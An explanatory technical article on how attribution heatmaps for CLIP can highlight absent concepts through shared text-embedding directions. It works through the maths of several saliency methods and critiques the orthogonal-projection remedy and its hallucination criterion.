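# Semantic leakage in CLIP attribution maps, and its removal by orthogonal projection

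## How CLIP matches images with text, and how heatmaps explain the match

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and developers have since built it into systems for image recognition, segmentation and image generation. CLIP gives a single score for the whole image, so to find out which regions produced it, researchers draw an attribution map (also called a saliency map), a heatmap that shows how much each region contributed to the score.

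Given a photograph of a dog and the prompt "cat", these maps often highlight the dog. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) trace this error to directions shared by CLIP's numerical representations of "cat" and "dog". Their method, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), removes these directions from the prompt's representation before the map is drawn.

### Two encoders and one score

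CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer, and the text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Each encoder ends in a linear projection that outputs a list of numbers, the embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length as lists, so both are points in one common space. As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, set out in their pseudocode, CLIP then rescales every embedding to length 1 and takes the dot product. With t for the text embedding and v for the image embedding, the score is

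S = ⟨t, v⟩ = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + t₃v₃ + …

Both vectors have length 1, so S is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To classify a photograph, a user embeds texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the label with the highest score. "Query" means both the text whose match we want to explain and its embedding t.

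CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each training step, it receives a batch of N pairs (Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768) and computes a score for every image with every text. With that batch size, there are about 1.07 billion pairings, of which 32,768 are correct. For each image, a softmax turns its N scores, multiplied by a learned factor, into probabilities that sum to 1, and the loss penalises probability assigned to the wrong texts. The same computation runs for each text across the N images. Adding the same constant to every score in a batch would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the loss depends on the gap between the scores of correct and wrong pairings, and the wrong pairings' scores need not be zero.

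CLIP's training task is also deliberately coarse. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow to train, so they switched to predicting which text as a whole belongs to which image. A photograph captioned "my dog on the beach" counts as one match for the entire frame. No term of the loss connects the word "dog" with the pixels that show it, so whatever CLIP encodes about location is a by-product of matching whole images with whole texts.

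SigLIP, a later model with the same overall design, replaces CLIP's softmax over the batch with a sigmoid loss computed separately for each image-text pair.

### Patch embeddings and the simplest map

A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, or token. The common ViT-B/16 model uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an input of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The network adds one more token, the class token, which corresponds to no patch. In every layer, the tokens exchange information through several attention heads. Each head has a matrix A whose entry in row i and column j is the weight with which token i takes in the content of token j. After the last layer, CLIP projects the class token's vector into the common space to get the image embedding v. SigLIP doesn't use a class token for this and instead combines the patch vectors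 through an extra attention layer with its own learned query (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024, *LeGrad*).

The 196 patch vectors are still there at the end. Sending them through the same projection as the class token, and scaling them to length 1, gives patch embeddings p₁ to p₁₉₆, which one can compare with text exactly as one compares v. The simplest attribution map does just that:

Mᵢ = ⟨t, pᵢ⟩

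Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, call this similarity map the most direct cue to CLIP's behaviour, since it needs no further computation. They arrange the values on the patch grid, interpolate them to the size of the image and rescale them for display. Before rescaling, the map is a linear function of the text embedding.

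The dot-product map may be low in faithfulness, the degree to which a map shows what the model's score depends on. CLIP computes its score S from v, and training never compared a patch embedding with any text, so a patch can resemble the query without having contributed to S. Li and colleagues, who propose a correction named CLIP Surgery in the same paper, found that the raw map tends to favour the background over the object and shows spots of noise at irrelevant places. They found this with both convolutional image encoders and Vision Transformers.

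### Four maps built from gradients

Most other methods start from the gradient of S, which measures how much the score would change if some quantity inside the image encoder changed slightly. The text can affect a map only through S, because CLIP's two encoders exchange nothing before the final dot product. Every activation and attention weight in the image encoder is therefore the same for every query. A heatmap of the raw attention weights does not depend on the text, and Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, class such maps as independent of the label being asked about.

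For a fixed image, S is linear in t, and so is any gradient of S. If the query is the sum of two vectors, the gradient for the query is the sum of the gradients for those vectors. The method's later steps determine whether the finished map keeps this property. A common next step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, but the ReLU of a sum can differ from the sum of the ReLUs. For example, the ReLU of 3 + (−2) is 1, while the ReLUs of 3 and −2 are 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

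**Grad-CAM** comes from convolutional networks. In the version that Bousselham and colleagues adapted for Vision Transformers, it works on the token vectors zᵢ of one chosen layer:

wₖ = average over all tokens i of ∂S/∂zᵢₖ

mapᵢ = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ zᵢₖ), up to a constant factor

The weight wₖ measures how strongly feature k raises the score, averaged over the tokens, and the map marks the patches where features that raise the score are active. The text affects the map through the weights, and a single ReLU is applied at the end. The choice of layer matters. After the final layer, only the class token is used to compute the score, so the gradient at every patch is zero, as Chefer and colleagues point out. Bousselham and colleagues got their best results for ViT-B/16 from layer 8.

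**AttentionCAM** applies the same idea to attention heads instead of features. Write Gₕ for the gradient of S with respect to the attention matrix Aₕ of head h in the last layer. In the formula that Bousselham and colleagues give,

wₕ = average of all entries of Gₕ

map = class-token row of Σₕ wₕ Aₕ

Each head gets one weight, wₕ, according to how much it matters to the score, and the map shows where the class token's attention falls in the heads that matter. The text affects the map through wₕ, and the formula contains no ReLU. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues used the name "GradCAM" for a method that also maps the heads of the last attention layer, so two tables with a Grad-CAM row may describe different methods.

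**CheferCAM**, the rule that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, introduced, takes in all layers. For each layer l it multiplies gradient and attention entry by entry (⊙), applies a ReLU and averages over heads. Then it multiplies the layers together:

Āₗ = average over heads of ReLU(G ⊙ A) in layer l

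R = (I + Ā_L) · … · (I + Ā₂) · (I + Ā₁)

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged. The class-token row of R is the map. The product follows influence along chains, from a patch to another token in an early layer and from there to the class token in a later one. Text enters in every factor, through G, and two non-linear steps follow. The ReLU breaks addition within each layer. The product across layers breaks even simple scaling: doubling the query doubles the terms that contain one Ā, quadruples those that contain two, and so on up to the number of layers.

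**LeGrad**, by Bousselham and colleagues, drops the attention weights and treats the gradient itself as the explanation. It also computes a separate score for each layer, the dot product of the query with the average of that layer's tokens. With Gₗ for the gradient of layer l's score with respect to that layer's attention,

mapⱼ = average over layers, heads and rows i of ReLU(Gₗ[i, j])

A patch scores high if more attention to it, from any token, would raise the match. The text affects the heatmap through the gradient of the match with respect to attention, and a ReLU sets each negative entry of that gradient to zero before the entries are averaged. For SigLIP, the method uses the attention weights of the pooling layer instead.

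### How the restated formulas differ

Bilgiç and colleagues test OSP on these four methods and on DAAM, a heatmap method for diffusion models. They rewrite all of them in a common scheme so they can treat them together, and this rewriting changes some of the methods.

| Method | Definition in the earlier papers | Restatement by Bilgiç and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | gradient with respect to token vectors; ReLU at the end | gradient with respect to the text embedding; no ReLU |
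| AttentionCAM | one averaged weight per head; no ReLU in the formula of Bousselham and colleagues | gradient times attention, entry by entry, then ReLU |
| CheferCAM | ReLU in each layer, then a product across layers | the same |
| LeGrad | ReLU on each gradient entry; a separate score for each layer | no ReLU; one final score for all layers |

The Grad-CAM entry cannot be meant literally. The derivative of ⟨t, v⟩ with respect to t is v, which does not depend on the text, so every query would get the same map. The Grad-CAM results that Bilgiç and colleagues report do differ between prompts for present and absent objects, so their code presumably takes the usual gradient. The change to LeGrad matters more, because their appendix concludes that LeGrad is linear in the text embedding, which is true only of the restated formula, without the ReLU. Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad without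 the ReLU by erasing image regions, starting with the least relevant, and tracking how well the model's accuracy held up. Removing the ReLU lowered the score from 54.5 to 52.0 on the larger ViT-L/14 model.

By the earlier definitions, only the dot-product map and AttentionCAM without its ReLU are strictly linear in the query. Grad-CAM and LeGrad are linear except for a ReLU, and CheferCAM is further from linear. Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge the ReLU in CheferCAM and AttentionCAM but argue that a linear approximation is good enough in practice.

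Different methods also produce different heatmaps for the same model. Bousselham and colleagues measured how well each map's bright area overlaps the named object on OpenImagesV7, a collection of photographs with labelled points. For ViT-B/16, LeGrad scored 48.4 per cent, Grad-CAM 8.7, and AttentionCAM and CheferCAM 5.9 each. Bousselham and colleagues invented LeGrad, and they tested only classes present in each image, so their results don't show how the maps behave for absent classes. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) compared Grad-CAM and CheferCAM, which it calls GAME, by their effect on CLIP's accuracy. When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced with noise, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and CheferCAM 0.336, a small difference on a test where lower is better. When the highest-ranked pixels were revealed on a blank canvas, where higher is better, CheferCAM did clearly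 better, with 0.361 against 0.268. A heatmap depends on both the model and the method, so a fault in it may come from either.

### What rescaling throws away

All the maps above end with the same cosmetic step. Raw values may be tiny or lie in a narrow band, so the software stretches them until the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

displayed value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

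The display uses min-max rescaling, which maps the lowest patch value to 0 and the highest to 1. Three patches with raw values 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 become 1, 0 and 0.5. Patches with a tenth of the response, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, become the same three values. So do 0.23, 0.21 and 0.22, where the response hardly varies across the image. The display keeps the order of the patches and their relative spacing but discards the absolute strength of the response.

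Rescaling loses little information when the query names something in the image, but much more when it names something absent. The raw map may then be faint everywhere, as it should be, but unless all its values are equal, rescaling raises its brightest patch to 1, the same value as in a correct map. Bousselham and colleagues cut their rescaled maps at 0.5 to outline objects, a rule that produces an outline for every query. To tell whether the object is there at all, a viewer has to look at the raw values or at S.

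By the same arithmetic, the length of the query vector t does not affect most displayed maps. Multiplying t by a positive number multiplies the dot-product, Grad-CAM, AttentionCAM and LeGrad maps by that number, and the rescaling cancels it. CheferCAM is the exception because it takes a product across layers.

### Projecting one vector onto another

The remedy that Bilgiç and colleagues propose uses projection to change the direction of the query. As an example of projection, take two arrows that start at the same point. Arrow a has length 1 and points due east. Arrow b runs 0.6 to the east and 0.8 to the north, so its length is also 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of b onto a is the eastward part of b, an arrow of length 0.6 that points east. This length is the dot product of a and b, which for arrows of length 1 is also the cosine of the angle between them. As a formula, the projection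 is ⟨b, a⟩ a.

Subtract the shadow from b, and what remains is an arrow of length 0.8 that points due north:

b − ⟨b, a⟩ a

This remainder is perpendicular to a, so its dot product with a is zero. The original arrow is the sum of its shadow along a and the remainder. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of coordinates instead of two, but the formula is the same. Bilgiç and colleagues use it to split the embedding of one concept along that of another. With "dog" for a and "cat" for b, the shadow is the part of "cat" that lies along "dog", and the remainder is the rest of "cat". The closer the two embeddings are, the shorter the remainder. At a cosine of 0.6 it has 0.8 of the original length, and at 0.9 it has about 0.44.

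## What counts as semantic leakage

Bilgiç and colleagues illustrate the fault with a photograph of a horse and a dog. They draw heatmaps for the queries "dog", "horse" and "sheep". The first two are positive prompts, which name something in the picture, and "sheep" is a negative prompt, which names something absent. The standard methods still highlight regions for "sheep". In a second photograph, of a giraffe and a zebra, they also highlight regions for "bird", although a bird is further in meaning from both animals.

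Bilgiç and colleagues use the term "explanation hallucination" for a map that highlights regions "not truly related to the given text prompt". This describes how the map looks, and a map can look wrong for several reasons. One is semantic leakage, the part of a query's map that comes from directions the query's embedding shares with other concepts.

If the map is linear in the query, one can calculate this part exactly. Suppose the cosine between "sheep" and "dog" is 0.6. Projection splits "sheep" into 0.6 times "dog" plus a remainder at right angles to "dog", so

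map for "sheep" = 0.6 × map for "dog" + map for the remainder

The first term is the leakage from "dog". Bilgiç and colleagues call it the ghost signal when the image contains a dog but no sheep.

Leakage is relative to some other concept. One can also split "sheep" along "horse" or "animal", and each split gives a different leaked part. A sheep is an animal, so it is debatable whether a response to the animal-like part of the query is a mistake. Leakage also affects positive prompts. If "dog" overlaps with "horse", the map for "dog" contains a weakened copy of the map for "horse", so some of the horse may light up even when the prompt is correct.

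The term "semantic leakage" also has meanings unrelated to heatmaps. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) uses it for cases where irrelevant details of a prompt influence the text a language model generates. In *Mitigating Semantic Leakage in Cross-lingual Embeddings via Orthogonality Constraint* (Ki, Park and Kim, 2024), it means that information about a sentence's language gets into the part of its embedding that should hold only its meaning. *Follow the Flow* (2025) applies it to text-to-image prompts in which one word distorts the meaning of an ambiguous neighbouring word.

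### Maps that mark the background

The dot-product map favours the background even when the prompt is correct. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, a paper on the ECLIP method that preceded the same group's CLIP Surgery. They subtracted the rescaled map's average value off the object from its average value on the object, so a positive score means the map favours the object. They queried only objects that were in the image, and the average score over three datasets was negative for all five CLIP image encoders they tested, between −19.1 and −23.9 on a scale from −100 to 100. With ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM also scored negative, at −12.3, while CheferCAM scored 6.5.

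Li and colleagues trace the reversal to pooling, which combines information from all patches into one image embedding. They first replaced the weights of CLIP's image encoder with those of DINO, a model trained on images alone, whose attention follows objects more closely, but the map still marked the background. Then they froze CLIP and trained new final projections under three kinds of pooling. Attention pooling, which CLIP uses, gave a contrast of −13.9, and plain averaging gave −4.1. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature, gave 16.7.

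Li and colleagues argue that averaging shifts features between object and background. For each feature, they found the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. Under max pooling these patches clustered together, but under the other two kinds of pooling they were scattered, often across the object's boundary. They call this semantic shift, but do not explain why CLIP is more sensitive to pooling than models trained on images alone. The later work on CLIP Surgery gave another reason. As *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) summarises it, the network's feed-forward layers push features towards the negative when they should identify a positive.

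Neither explanation involves a second concept, so the fault is not semantic leakage. Li and colleagues also reduced it with a much cruder fix. They replaced each value of the rescaled map with 1 minus that value, and the overlap with the object rose from 18.4 to 36.1 per cent for ViT-B/16. This would not fix semantic leakage, because inverting a "sheep" map that marks the dog would mark everything except the dog.

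Both faults can occur in the same map, though. The leaked part of the "sheep" map copies the "dog" map, including its errors, so if the "dog" map marks the grass, the leaked part does too.

### When the model itself is wrong

An attribution map can be accurate even when the model makes a mistake. If CLIP gives "sheep" a high score because of a dog in the image, a map that marks the dog shows correctly where the score came from.

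CLIP gives high scores to things that are absent from an image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested this for classifiers that use CLIP scores as a list of an image's visible features. For a feature closely associated with one class, such as a part of an animal, it compared three sets of images: the class with the feature in view, the same class without it, and another class that lacks it. On a dataset of birds, the average scores were 15.58, 15.61 and 12.73 (apparently cosines multiplied by 100), so the score depended on the kind of bird and hardly at all on whether the part was visible. Images without the feature scored higher than images with it in half of the comparisons on this dataset, and in 40 per cent of those on each of two others, a dataset of monuments and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled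 photographs.

Shared directions can cause this kind of error as well. CLIP's score is linear in the query, so the score for "sheep" contains 0.6 times the score for "dog", just as the map does. A map with leakage may therefore be entirely faithful to the score. Finding out whether the model is wrong requires comparing the scores. If "dog" scores higher than "sheep", CLIP has ranked the two labels correctly, but a viewer may take the "sheep" map as evidence of a sheep. If "sheep" scores higher, the model is wrong, and drawing the map differently will not correct the error.

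Combinations of words are harder to classify. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) gave CLIP an image of a red square and a green circle and drew Grad-CAM maps for several prompts. The map for "a green circle" marked the circle. The map for "a green square" marked both shapes, although the image contained green and a square only separately. The embedding of "a green square" very likely shares directions with those of "a red square" and "a green circle", which would make this leakage. But Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues look for the cause in the image encoder, where they found single neurons that respond to several features, such as circles and squares. They describe the correlation between such overlaps and CLIP's confusions as weak. Their single green square example doesn't establish which cause is responsible.

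### False objects in generated text

Chat-style vision models make an error with a similar name, object hallucination, in which they mention an object that is not in the image, such as a sheep. Benchmarks for this error examine the model's words. Among those that Bilgiç and colleagues list, CHAIR measures false objects in captions, POPE uses yes-no questions about objects, and THRONE covers free-form descriptions.

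CLIP cannot make this error because it writes no text. A chat model writes its answer word by word, and the words that usually come next can outweigh what is in the image. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) attribute object hallucinations to such language patterns overriding weak or ambiguous visual evidence. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) gives the image a larger role. In its experiments, increasing a model's attention to certain regions made the model more likely to answer that an object was present, whether or not it was. This is closer to leakage, because the model treats regions that show something else as evidence for the absent object. But the result is still a false statement, and it can occur without a heatmap.

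Bilgiç and colleagues claim that their geometry connects faulty heatmaps with hallucinated outputs, but their experiments measure only heatmaps. They tested OSP on LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that contains a frozen CLIP image encoder. They changed the query used to draw the encoder's heatmap and left the language model unchanged, so the test can't show whether OSP would make LLaVA mention fewer absent objects.

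### Maps that cannot show absence

Because of min-max rescaling, the map will almost always highlight some patch for "sheep", "violin" or a string of random letters, even if the query shares no direction with anything in the image. *PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate measure of absence to CLIP because the usual map must assign relevance somewhere, even when the object is missing.

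The problem predates CLIP. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows two attention maps for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A shared semantic direction is an unlikely explanation, because a husky and a flute have little meaning in common. Some attention maps barely depend on the label.

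Maps that can't show absence are also hard to use. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants tried to predict whether an image classifier would classify an image correctly. Heatmaps helped, but participants who saw them were right only 60.7 per cent of the time. Across all conditions, participants expected the classifier to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in 42.9 per cent. The study concludes that a heatmap can highlight evidence for a class but does not show when evidence is missing.

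A peak that comes only from rescaling can fall anywhere, whereas leakage from "dog" follows the pattern of the "dog" map. Rescaling also makes weak leakage look strong. If the remainder contributes nothing, even a leaked copy at a cosine of 0.1 appears at full brightness.

### The formal criterion

Bilgiç and colleagues also give a formal definition of hallucination. For an image that contains class A and not class B, hallucination occurs if

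mean of the map for B ≥ mean of the map for A

where each mean runs over all positions in the image. Averaging discards everything about location. A map with all its weight on the dog has the same mean as a map with the same total weight on the sky.

For some maps, the criterion amounts to a test of classification. Kazmierczak and colleagues use a map that splits CLIP's score S into contributions from the individual tokens. A residual collects the terms that this split does not cover, which they treat as small:

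sum of map values = S − residual

The maps for "sheep" and "dog" have the same number of positions, so comparing their means is the same as comparing their sums. If the residuals are small or nearly equal, it is also the same as comparing the scores. The "sheep" map then meets the criterion when CLIP scores "sheep" higher than "dog", which is a misclassification and can happen with or without leakage.

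The dot-product map gives a similar result. The mean of ⟨t, pᵢ⟩ over all patches equals the dot product of t with the average patch embedding, so the criterion depends on which label is closer to that average. Maps that apply a ReLU do not add up to the score in this way, so the equivalence doesn't hold for them.

The criterion can also miss leakage that fills the whole map. For example, an image might have four patches, with a dog in the first. The cosine between "sheep" and "dog" would again be 0.6, and the remainder of "sheep" would produce no response anywhere.

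| Map | Patch 1 (dog) | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", raw | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "sheep", raw | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| "dog", rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "sheep", rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The "sheep" map consists entirely of leakage and looks identical to the "dog" map on screen. Its raw mean is 0.09, below the "dog" map's 0.15, so the definition doesn't count it as a hallucination. After rescaling, the two means are equal, and because the definition counts ties, the map qualifies. The result in this example therefore depends on rescaling, which the definition doesn't mention.

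The raw result is not peculiar to these numbers. For a linear map and a cosine c,

mean for "sheep" = c × mean for "dog" + mean for the remainder

Suppose the mean for "dog" is positive and c lies between 0 and 1. The mean for "sheep" can then reach the mean for "dog" only if the remainder, the part of "sheep" at right angles to "dog", contributes at least (1 − c) times the mean for "dog". With c = 0.6, that is 40 per cent of it. Leakage from "dog" therefore makes the criterion easier to meet but cannot meet it alone.

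A nearly flat map, which singles out nothing, can also meet the criterion for hallucination. Raw values of 0.16, 0.17, 0.16 and 0.17 for "sheep" have a mean of 0.165, which is above the 0.15 for "dog". The definition also assumes that only one class is present. In the photograph of the horse and the dog, the "sheep" map might have a higher mean than one animal's map and a lower mean than the other's. Bilgiç and colleagues extend their algebra to images with several objects but state the criterion only for images with one.

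Their main experiments use a different measure, AUROC, which they describe as a direct test of success against hallucination. They pool the pixels of two maps of the same image, one for a present concept and one for an absent concept. AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen pixel on the object in the first map has a higher value than a randomly chosen pixel from the rest of the pool, with ties counting half. In the four-patch example, the raw maps would get a perfect AUROC of 1.00 and the rescaled maps 0.93, even though the "sheep" map is pure leakage. The penalty is small because the dog fills only one patch, and a larger object would increase the penalty. AUROC can rise because there is less leakage, or because the map of the present object is sharper, since the pool also includes that map's background pixels.

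## The linear-algebra account of leakage

Bilgiç and colleagues explain leakage with two premises: the text embeddings of different concepts are not orthogonal, and an attribution map is linear in the text embedding. If both are true, the map for an absent concept contains a scaled copy of the map for a present one. They call this lemma Linear Semantic Leakage.

In their paper on CLIP Surgery, Li and colleagues had already observed that classes with high scores influence the maps of some other classes and cause false activations there. Their method includes a correction for this. The lemma is an attempt to derive the effect from the angle between two text embeddings.

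### The derivation

Let a be the text embedding of concept A, say "dog", and b that of concept B, say "cat", with θ for the angle between them. Both have length 1, so projecting b onto a gives

b = cos θ · a + b⊥

Here b⊥ is the remainder, which is perpendicular to a and has length √(1 − cos² θ). Now write f(image, t) for the procedure that turns an image and a text embedding t into a map, and V_A and V_B for the maps of the two concepts. If f is linear in t, scaling t scales the map by the same number, and the map for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their maps. Therefore

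V_B = f(image, cos θ · a + b⊥)

V_B = cos θ · f(image, a) + f(image, b⊥)

V_B = cos θ · V_A + f(image, b⊥)

The term cos θ · V_A is the ghost signal. It vanishes only if the two text embeddings are perpendicular or the "dog" map is zero.

CLIP's text embeddings are far from perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.59 between the names of ImageNet classes. Bilgiç and colleagues note that the ghost signal can dominate the map if the angle is small. But if "cat" and "dog" had the average cosine, the part of "cat" along "dog" would have length 0.59 and the remainder would have length 0.81. The part along "dog" is longer only when the cosine exceeds about 0.71, meaning an angle of less than 45 degrees.

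### An example with three patches

An example with three coordinates is enough to show the calculation. Let the text embedding of "dog" be (1, 0, 0) and that of "cat" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The image has three patches, showing a dog, grass and sky. Each patch embedding also has length 1, up to rounding. The third coordinate represents everything in a patch that neither text describes.

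| Patch | Patch embedding | "dog" map | Ghost signal (0.6 × "dog" map) | Remainder | "cat" map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.8, 0.3, 0.52) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Grass | (0.3, 0.1, 0.95) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Sky | (0.1, 0.1, 0.99) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Each value in a map is a dot product. For "cat" at the dog patch, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72. The first product is the ghost signal and the second comes from the remainder, so two thirds of the response to "cat" at this patch is a copy of the response to "dog".

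Min-max rescaling turns the "dog" map into 1, 0.29 and 0, and the "cat" map into 1, 0.21 and 0. Both maps then show a bright dog, slightly warm grass and a dark sky. The raw values, 0.80 for "dog" and 0.72 for "cat", were weak evidence that "dog" fits better, but rescaling removes this difference.

Bilgiç and colleagues set out to explain errors such as a "cat" map that marks the dog, but this map does not meet their criterion for hallucination. Its mean is 0.37, below the "dog" map's 0.40. The ghost signal contributes 0.24 to the "cat" map's mean and the remainder contributes 0.13, less than the 0.16 needed to reach 0.40. The map still fails the criterion after rescaling, when the "cat" and "dog" means are 0.40 and 0.43.

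The remainder is also highest at the dog patch, at 0.24, compared with 0.08 each for the grass and the sky. Subtracting the ghost signal completely and rescaling the remainder gives 1, 0 and 0, which still marks the dog. The second coordinate might stand for a feature such as whiskers, which the text encoder associates with "cat" but not "dog", and which the image encoder partly detects in the dog. The shared direction therefore accounts for most of the response in this example, but it is not the only reason the "cat" map highlights the dog.

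### Which maps are linear

The proof of the lemma treats every method as linear in the text embedding. Bilgiç and colleagues concede exceptions in their appendix, including DAAM, CheferCAM and AttentionCAM, and defend the approximation with a Taylor expansion. How much of the lemma holds depends on the method.

| Method | Non-linear step | What holds for the raw map |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product map | none | the lemma, exactly |
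| AttentionCAM without its ReLU | none | the lemma, exactly |
| AttentionCAM with ReLU, Grad-CAM, LeGrad | ReLU | an upper limit in place of an equation |
| CheferCAM | ReLU and a product across layers | leakage without a fixed proportion |
| DAAM | softmax over the words of the prompt | leakage without a fixed proportion |

The ReLU of a sum is never greater than the sum of the ReLUs. For AttentionCAM with a ReLU, Grad-CAM and LeGrad, the lemma therefore becomes an inequality that holds at every patch, provided that the cosine is positive:

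"cat" map ≤ 0.6 × "dog" map + map for the remainder

The two sides of the inequality can differ because a shared direction can also suppress a response. Suppose that, at one entry of an attention matrix, "dog" produces −0.5 before the ReLU and the remainder of "cat" produces 0.2. The ReLU turns the "dog" value into 0. The value for "cat" is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.2 = −0.1, which also becomes 0, while the right-hand side is 0.2. The overlap with "dog" has removed a response that belonged to "cat" alone, and no one could tell this from the two finished maps.

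The product across layers makes the lemma apply even less closely to CheferCAM. If the remainder of "cat" produced nothing, so that the query acted like 0.6 times "dog", influence through one layer's attention would shrink to 0.6 of its strength, but influence through all twelve layers of ViT-B/16 would shrink to about 0.002. The map would be a distorted copy of the "dog" map, with the long chains of influence almost gone. Bilgiç and colleagues answer that the ghost signal enters every layer linearly before the ReLU. This is correct and means that shared directions affect the CheferCAM map, but it doesn't determine by how much.

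*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines **DAAM**, a method for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. DAAM collects the model's cross-attention weights, which link each position in the image with each word of the prompt. To make a map for each word, it enlarges these weights to the size of the image and adds them up over attention heads, layers and generation steps. A softmax makes the weights of all words at one position add up to 1, so a word's map also depends on the other words in the prompt.

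The softmax breaks proportionality. If "dog" has a score of 2 before the softmax at some position and the only other word has a score of 0, "dog" gets a weight of 0.88. A query that is 0.6 times "dog" would score 1.2 in its place and get a weight of 0.77, well above the 0.53 that the lemma would give. At a position where "dog" scores −2, its weight is 0.12, while the scaled query gets 0.23 and is brighter than the original.

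DAAM maps overlap more when two words are related in meaning. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". About half of the prompts paired cohyponyms, words that belong to the same broader category, and the rest paired unrelated things such as a cake and a bus. The researchers took the area of each word's map above 0.4 of the map's maximum and measured the overlap between the two areas as intersection over union. The average was 46.7 per cent for cohyponyms and 22.9 per cent for the other pairs.

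Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a failure to draw both objects. Stable Diffusion often drew only one of two related animals. Both objects appeared in 52 per cent of the images for cohyponyms and 61 per cent for the others. If both words shaped the same animal, their maps should overlap. Tang and colleagues found that failed images and related words each increased the overlap independently, so failed images don't explain all of the difference. They didn't compare the overlap with the cosines of the text embeddings.

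### Several objects in one image

The lemma covers an image with one relevant object. For an image with several, A₁ to A_m, Bilgiç and colleagues project b onto all their text embeddings at once:

b = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β_m a_m + b⊥

Here b⊥ is perpendicular to every one of the embeddings a₁ to a_m. Linearity then gives

V_B = β₁V_A₁ + β₂V_A₂ + … + β_m V_A_m + f(image, b⊥)

The map for the absent concept contains a mixture of the maps for all the objects present. In the photograph of the horse and the dog, the "sheep" map would contain some of the "horse" map and some of the "dog" map.

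Bilgiç and colleagues describe the coefficients β as the semantic similarity between the absent concept and each present one. With one object, β is indeed the cosine. With several, it generally isn't, because the embeddings of the present objects overlap with each other. To find the coefficients for two objects, one solves two equations:

β₁ + β₂⟨a₁, a₂⟩ = ⟨b, a₁⟩

β₁⟨a₁, a₂⟩ + β₂ = ⟨b, a₂⟩

If the cosine between each pair of "sheep", "horse" and "dog" is 0.6, the coefficients for "horse" and "dog" are both 0.375. They are lower than the cosine because "horse" and "dog" share part of their direction, and the projection counts that part only once. If the cosine is instead 0.8 between "horse" and "dog", 0.7 between "sheep" and "horse", and 0.5 between "sheep" and "dog", the coefficient is 0.83 for "horse" and −0.17 for "dog".

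The "dog" map thus has a negative coefficient, although "sheep" and "dog" have a positive cosine. The dog in the photograph may still light up in the "sheep" map, because the "horse" map also responds to it. At a patch whose embedding matched "dog" exactly, the two terms would add up to 0.83 × 0.8 − 0.17 = 0.5, the cosine of "sheep" and "dog". So the coefficients do not show how bright each object will be in the "sheep" map.

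### Which of two maps is the ghost

The lemma begins with an image that contains an object of class A, but the proof never uses this fact. The same steps work with the two concepts exchanged:

V_A = cos θ · V_B + f(image, a⊥)

Here a⊥ is the part of "dog" perpendicular to "cat". In the example, the "dog" map has a value of 0.80 at the dog patch, of which 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.43 is a scaled copy of the "cat" map. Algebraically, more than half of a correct response to a dog comes from the "cat" term, even though there is no cat at that patch. The two equations hold for any image, including one with neither animal in it.

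We can call one of the terms a ghost signal only if we already know which animal is in the picture. The lemma shows that two related queries have related maps, whether the first map, the second or neither is right. Part of the overlap may not be specific to either animal, because nearly all of CLIP's text embeddings share a common direction, whatever they name.

### What the angle leaves open

Bilgiç and colleagues conclude that the cosine directly controls hallucination. They also claim that the severity of hallucination is "predictive solely from the geometry of the text embedding ...". The lemma does not support this, because its last term, f(image, b⊥), depends on the image and can be as large as the ghost signal or larger.

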